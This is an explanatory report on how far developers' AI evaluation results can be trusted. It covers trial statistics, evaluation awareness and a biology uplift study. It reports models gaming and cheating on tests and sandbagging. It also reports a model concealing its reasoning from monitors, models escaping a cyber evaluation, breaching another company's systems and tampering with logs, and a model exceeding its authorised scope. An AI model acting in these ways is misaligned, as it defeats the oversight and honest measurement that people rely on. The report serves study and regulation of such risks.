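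Evaluators can also try each task more often. Bean and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which a model's best results came from answers it was unlikely to give. The model could do the tasks but usually didn't. An attacker can keep trying, so an average over a few attempts may understate the danger.

One way to judge whether the testers tried hard enough is to see how the score changes as the model gets more attempts or better tools. If the score is still rising, the test has not reached the model's limit. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, although a new technique could raise it again. A developer that reports only the final score leaves out the best available evidence on this point, perhaps unintentionally.

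Calling a score a lower bound also assumes that it isn't inflated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score, because the model may have learned about these flaws in training. The score could overstate how well Astra would do with unfamiliar flaws. A score of 100% also means that the test is saturated, so it can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model.

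### What zero failures in 300 trials can rule out

Suppose the tasks, scoring and elicitation are all sound, and the model fails in none of 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were above 1%, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

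A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean trials are too few to distinguish zero from one in a thousand. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million clean trials. That may be feasible for short questions with automatic scoring, but it rarely is for tasks that take an AI agent several hours.

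OpenAI ran one much larger test, a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work. Even zero failures on that many independent tasks would not rule out a failure rate of about 55 in a million. The test did flag misbehaviour, but Astra got roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is informative, though it cannot show that serious misbehaviour never happens.

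The bound of 1% also depends on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times. If the model always responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the developer learns no more from the 300 trials than from 30. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which allows 95,000 failures in a million uses.

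In real tests, the results of similar trials are usually partly correlated. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group of similar trials, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 to 1. With 300 trials in groups of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is about 55. If the model fails none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is a little over 5%. Trials can resemble each other because the same person wrote them or because a language model generated them from one template. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed included material generated by language models. A developer that reports 300 trials should therefore say how many different scenarios they covered.

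The calculation also treats real uses as random draws from the same pool as the trials, but attackers look for whatever works and repeat it. In one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.23%. Yet if each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. For some of its other tests, OpenAI reports how often the model resists every one of a given number of attempts, which is much closer to what a regulator needs to know about misuse.

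### From the screen to the laboratory

OpenAI's biology questions rest on the hypothesis that learning to work in a laboratory is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and that a model which answers troubleshooting questions well could help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help improves novices' laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). The participants worked separately in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

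The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the product. The AI models were the best from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

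Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cited the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help would be misusing it.

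Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers devised it after the trial.

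The trial gives good reason to doubt that a high score on biology questions translates directly into success in the laboratory. The researchers chose models that had done well on such questions, but in the laboratory the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results may come from poor elicitation, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph.

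However, the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, and people have become better at using them. On the other hand, the tasks were in some respects easier than the real thing, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain their own materials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

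The risk from a model depends on how many people try to misuse it and how many of them the police stop, as well as on how much the model helps each one. No test of the model can measure the first two, so even a precise figure for how much AI helps a novice would not establish the risk. Suppose AI raises each person's chance of making a dangerous virus from 5% to 7%. If ten people try each year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.7 a year. If a thousand try, it rises from 50 to 70.

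Researchers have not agreed on how to combine such numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI consists of. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods for risk modelling but does not define them. Nuclear engineers have been calculating the probability of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators since the 1970s. They can list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can yet list them for a general-purpose model, so any probability of catastrophe in a developer's filing relies on a lot of expert judgement.

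### How mature is the science?

People who do this work acknowledge its limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, thinks the field has not worked out how to evaluate even simple AI systems, and that the problem gets worse as testers move from a single model to groups of autonomous agents. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt of the research nonprofit Transluce describes finding that models change their behaviour slightly depending on who they believe is asking, a problem the field does not know how to fix.

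Evaluators have some interest in saying that their field needs more time and money. But developers also acknowledge the limits of their test results, even though they would benefit if everyone took those results at face value. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

All of these people think evaluations have some value. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen said there was now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

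The most dependable kind of test is probably a demonstration that a model can do something, when the result is easy to check. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer that it has not seen before, testers can confirm that the attack worked, and one success is enough to show that the model has the ability. They still need to rule out that the model learned the answer in training or that a person did the difficult part.

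Comparisons between models come next, if testers use the same tasks and settings for both models. Many flaws in the tasks then affect both scores, as seems to have happened with FrontierMath. A comparison can mislead if one model has seen more of the answers or refuses more often, but testers can check for both problems. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a model helps people do something harmful, but it takes months, and Hong and colleagues found that even 153 participants can be too few.

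Tests are least dependable when a developer uses them to show that a model lacks an ability or will almost never misbehave. Supporting these claims requires strong elicitation, a very large and varied sample, and conditions close to real use. They are also the claims a developer most needs to make to get permission to release a model.

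## What if the model recognises or games the test?

The flaws described so far come from the people who design and run a test, but the model's own behaviour can also spoil the result. A model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may not behave as it would with real users. A model can also game the test by earning the score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. It may do this without any sign that it has recognised the test, or recognise the test and still do the task honestly.

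Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a separate problem. It makes the model's score too low, whereas gaming usually makes the score too high. Evaluation awareness can push a score either way. IAPS, an American think tank, explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that an aware model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, or seem more honest and cooperative than usual on a test of propensity. Both would make the model look safer than it is.

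### How often models notice a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the model's awareness of being tested rose. This training rewarded o3 for solving difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of alignment-test runs in which o3's written-out reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on any alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

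This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce evaluation awareness. It is weaker evidence that awareness makes a model behave better, because in many of the tests o3 misbehaved about as often as before, or more. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the testers want.

Experiments that suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test give stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this suppression made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects on most other behaviour. Hugobowne's notes in *Evaluation Awareness* describe a similar result for a later Anthropic model, which even with the suppression behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without it. Ordinary tests may therefore overstate how often these models would refuse a harmful request. But Anthropic points out that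 the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report on its models' awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had other models conduct about 4,100 investigations of the model's behaviour and scored how much it speculated about being in a test. The score was in line with previous models. This offers limited reassurance, because in June Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of awareness significant and added that the model did not always voice it.

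Anthropic also uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it, and behaved well. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases the model seemed to represent its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic applied the tool to an early version of the model, mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results can't show how often the released version treats a situation as graded or fake.

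### What the measurements miss

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for both stated and unstated awareness in six openly available models. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Given one ordinary conversation and one benchmark question, the probe picked out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50% for guessing.

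However, when another AI model reviewed the six models' answers to test questions, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The prompts that the probe rated most test-like were also hardly more likely than others to make a model mention a test. The probe may exaggerate awareness by detecting differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and ordinary conversation. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of three of the models towards the "test" side, those models mentioned tests more often, so the signal has at least some connection to awareness.

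Unspoken awareness of being tested could change a model's safety score considerably. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more often. Suppose a model mentions a test in 5% of runs and is 10 percentage points more likely to refuse in those runs, which raises its overall refusal rate by half a point. If the model is aware in 60% of runs, and awareness has the same effect whether spoken or not, the rate rises by 6 points. A developer that reports only the 5% has not ruled out the larger effect.

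Test awareness can be hard to count even when a model writes it in its reasoning. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice that o3 was using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. A drop in the count is also hard to interpret. In one test of whether o3 would falsify records, reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% of runs late in the experimental training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

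Sometimes the best response is to withhold the result. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had often recognised the test. A developer that leaves a result out of a filing for this reason should say so, or the regulator may assume that nobody ran the test.

### Underperforming on purpose

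Researchers have good evidence that models sometimes sandbag in artificial scenarios. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. In one test, OpenAI told o3 that a high score would block its release. Misaligned behaviour in that test rose from 1.7% of runs late in the experimental training to 10.8% in the released model. During the experimental training, o3 also reasoned increasingly about the evaluation, but this reasoning did not increase in a version where a low score would block release. o3 therefore seems to have been responding to the incentive, not just to the mention of a test.

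There is much less evidence that sandbagging has distorted a real test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from such tests of Mythos 5.1, 500 on biological and chemical weapons and 300 on cybersecurity. A grader model rated each one for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader would have caught any sandbagging and the transcripts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.4%. But the grader had access only to what Mythos 5.1 wrote, and Anthropic called the audit "lightweight".

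Relying on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour is becoming riskier. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the Astra system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can do this. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

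OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. The results show that Astra can conceal sandbagging, but they don't show that it does so without instructions. Even so, clean transcripts from Astra are weaker evidence than those from a model that cannot hide its reasoning.

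Other developers' models may become harder to read too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several safety experts feared competitors would copy and extend Astra's more efficient design until humans could not read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### Three scores from one set of runs

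Gaming is the best documented of these problems, because testers can often see it in the record of a run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, and detected more of it by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR followed its usual rule and counted cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it left out the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.

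The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those runs. Ten hours is therefore above the model's time horizon under the first rule, below it under the second and exactly at it under the third. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates for Sol are also extrapolations far beyond the tasks METR tested.

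If a filing gave only the 11.3-hour figure, a regulator would conclude that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and would see little reason to ask for new safeguards. If it saw only the 71-hour figure, or nearly nine eight-hour working days, it might conclude that Sol was a major advance and ask for more tests before release. If it also saw the interval, it would realise that the data were consistent with horizons from 13 hours to more than five working years. If it saw only the 270-hour figure, it might conclude that Sol could complete a project of nearly seven working weeks on its own and ask whether AI research was about to be automated.

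The lowest figure is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly after cheating failed. The highest includes credit for finding loopholes, a real and possibly dangerous skill, but not the one the tasks are meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it meant the outside evaluator's conclusion depended partly on the developer's own tests.

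Gaming can also make very little difference to a score. After a better check found three more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic cut Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, the company flagged 11 solutions, blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again. The model still got eight right. Where testers have the resources, closing the loophole and repeating the task is better than any rule for counting gamed answers, because it shows what the model can do without the loophole.

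### When a test does not stay a test

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and said the models had been running with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to help them pass the test and had no malicious intent.

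METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that the models spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Testers need those logs to tell whether a model has cheated, so a regulator should ask how a developer protects them from the model. Besides damaging the evidence, the incident involved a real intrusion into another company's systems.

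The incident does not show how often tests go wrong in this way, and it mainly involved one model OpenAI had not released. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. So a developer can have evidence that its tests are unsound and still report the scores in good faith.

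### Outside testers and training records

A model can also recognise or game a test written by an outside evaluator, so hiring one does not remove these problems. METR, an outside evaluator, could not get a robust figure for Sol. Heidari and colleagues describe another that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. An outsider's test may be less familiar to the model but can still be recognisable, since o3's awareness of being tested rose without any training on alignment tests.

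Outside evaluators may also see less of a model's reasoning than the developer does. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning records and 2.6% of the summaries that many users see instead, so an evaluator with only the summaries would have missed about half of the cases. OpenAI did give METR the full reasoning for Sol. Outside tests can still catch what a developer overlooks, and Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught its recent incidents.

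The developer's main advantage is its training records, which can help explain the model's behaviour. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related cheating had spread to exercises the model had not trained on. The company removed the faulty exercises from future training runs. An evaluator with only the finished model might have seen the cheating but could not have traced it to those exercises.

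Developers can also run new experiments on versions of a model saved at different points in training. OpenAI took several such versions of o3 and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and an opposing authority preferred the reverse. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy used the style in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the 40-percentage-point gap would measure how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. OpenAI found that the gap grew over training, which suggests that o3 increasingly fitted its answers to the grader's preferences.

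Records can also show whether a developer penalised suspicious-looking reasoning during training, which might teach a model to hide that reasoning. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI could detect it, and warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in a future model could mean that the model had learned to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check with ordinary pre-release tests, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to trace serious misbehaviour back to the conditions of training and use, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigation.

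## How do developers' published results hold up when others check them?

Outsiders can check a published evaluation by reading the developer's report for missing details and weak reasoning, or by rerunning the test. Reading takes much less work, so researchers have done far more of it.

### What the reports leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model against 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers looked for evaluations on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label training data, and scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 results with little about the method, and a 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Developers' reports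 averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect. A developer's report got a 0 for every subject it did not cover, but the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it had evaluated bias. If 70% of the developers' scores were zeros and the rest averaged 2.57, their overall average would still be 0.77, so they could be describing the tests they do publish almost as well as outsiders do. The real average for the subjects they covered is probably lower than 2.57, because few of their reports got a 3 on any subject.

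The study is better evidence of what developers omit. Only 8% of their release reports covered labour conditions. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for three early models (OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2) but only vaguely for the most recent release in the sample, so it knew how to report them. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help product adoption, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". This gives little reason to trust voluntary reports, but it suggests that filing requirements can change what companies test.

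Reuel and her co-authors left out tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at those tests in the reports for three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a checklist they had helped to write. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also gave the developers a chance to object.

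At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. No report fully described its elicitation or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. Some elicitation methods could help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer may have good reason not to publish them. Reed and colleagues suggest the developer could show them to an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the testing was sound.

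These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a wider and more recent review, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. The reviewers found that no company had run a trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Companies also paid little attention to the risks of using a model internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said this testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

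The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its reviewers' grades involve a lot of judgement. It also had no way to verify what the companies told it. A grade could be too high because a company overstated its work, or too low because it kept good work private.

The gaps are wider for AI agents, which combine a model with tools and memory to carry out tasks by itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system card. The researchers judged 13 agents to have the most advanced level of autonomy, and only four of those had any published safety evaluation. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may consider the model's system card enough, even though the agent can have tools and permissions that the tests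 of the model did not include.

### Results that nobody else can repeat

Developers often publish scores without the settings that another team would need to reproduce them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*. They checked whether the results included a few basic settings, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness and any limits on the run. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

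Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' included only 16.6% on average. Some of this may be due to how the database collects results, since a setting in the appendix of a long report could easily get lost. In an earlier review of 20 reports on leading models, *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

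Some results would be impossible for ordinary researchers to repeat even with a full description. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found this for several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card, because they depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula noted that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how it compared models. An authority that can demand a developer's test records and access to its model, as the AI Office can, can get around this problem.

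Missing settings matter most when a developer compares its model with another one. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) studied a random sample of 40 release reports for openly available models. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as the new one in only eight of the reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere in 22. Two language models from different companies classified the reports and a third settled their disagreements, so individual classifications may be wrong, but the first two mostly agreed on whether developers had rerun the competing models or copied their scores.

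Copied scores would be a particular problem when a developer uses an older model's results to claim the EU Code's exemption from outside testing. Suppose the older model scored 60% with five attempts at each task, and the new one scores 55% with a single attempt. The new model would look slightly weaker, even though it would score about 98% with five attempts if each attempt had an independent 55% chance of success (1 − 0.45⁵). The AI Office should ask whether the developer ran both models itself, with the same settings.

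### Do the results support the conclusions?

A report can describe its methods fully and still not justify its conclusion. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique by a single author, argued that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that the companies usually failed to explain why such results meant the models were safe.

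Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good example. It compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

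This doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Models from the same period did well on written questions but gave novices little help in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. But when a report leaves out the expert scores, readers have no reason to ask why expert-level answers are acceptable, and the developer does not have to explain.

Practice has improved in places since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave a threshold for each of its four main biology tests. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But the reviewers for the 2026 index still found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds in their safety frameworks, so outsiders often can't tell what evidence would lead a company to add safeguards.

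### Choosing which score to publish

Reviewers of published reports can't tell how many other tests a developer ran. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could privately test several versions of a model there, keep the best one's score and withdraw the rest.

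The researchers simulated a family of model versions whose true scores averaged 1,200. A company that privately tested 20 of them could expect its best score to be about 50 points higher than if it had tested only one. On the Arena's type of scale, a 50-point lead over another model means winning about 57% of votes against it. A company with a slightly weaker family of models could therefore overtake a competitor that had submitted only one version.

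Private testing can reasonably be defended, because companies want to know what people think of a model before they release it, and choosing the best of 20 versions is ordinary product development. If the versions differ in quality, some of the 50 points reflects a better model. The rest is luck, because the highest-scoring version is likely to be one that got favourable votes by chance. A fresh round of voting on the chosen version would remove most of that luck. Private testing is unfair when the original score is published, or when competitors don't know that they could test privately too.

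A company would usually benefit from choosing its lowest score on a safety test. It could try several wordings of the questions, or several ways of handling refusals, and report the result that made the model look least dangerous. Each choice might be defensible, and the employees who made it might honestly think it was the best one. The simulation shows that a single good score means less when its publisher had many to choose from, so an authority needs to know how many there were. It doesn't show that any developer chooses scores this way in its filings.

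### Running the test again

The most direct check is for somebody else to repeat the test, but this is rare. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed between parties by more than 5%. In the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%).

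That doesn't mean half of the results were wrong. The 5% cut-off ignores chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two properly conducted runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Different settings can explain many of the remaining gaps.

OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to distinguish between the two models.

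SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't broken any rule. The two versions also used slightly different sets of questions. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, which was probably false.

The harness can make an even bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its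 own models. It also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of a long game (known as compaction).

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

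OpenAI had already argued for its own set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that both features are part of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so its set-up was closer to real use.

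ARC Prize replied, in effect, that the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a model can do with the software its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them clearly.

A regulator concerned about misuse should give more weight to the second kind of result, since an attacker will use whatever works best.

 

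Accurate scores can mislead when they come from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%. The figure was accurate, since ARC Prize had measured it. But according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage, including TNW's own, widely compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score look nearly thirteen times as high as Sol's. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

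### When developers act on bad results

Developers also publish results that count against them, and sometimes change their plans in response. OpenAI based its August 2026 warning about Astra's cyber capabilities on its own internal evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

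In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This result is harder to dismiss as advertising than a warning that a model may be too good at hacking, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and delaying a flagship product is expensive. The case is good evidence that developers' own tests can find serious problems, and that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of them.

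A company will not necessarily act on a bad result. The 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The public also can't work out how often bad results change decisions, because that would require counting the ones that changed nothing, and companies have little reason to publish those.

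## How far should a favourable result from an interested party change a regulator's mind?

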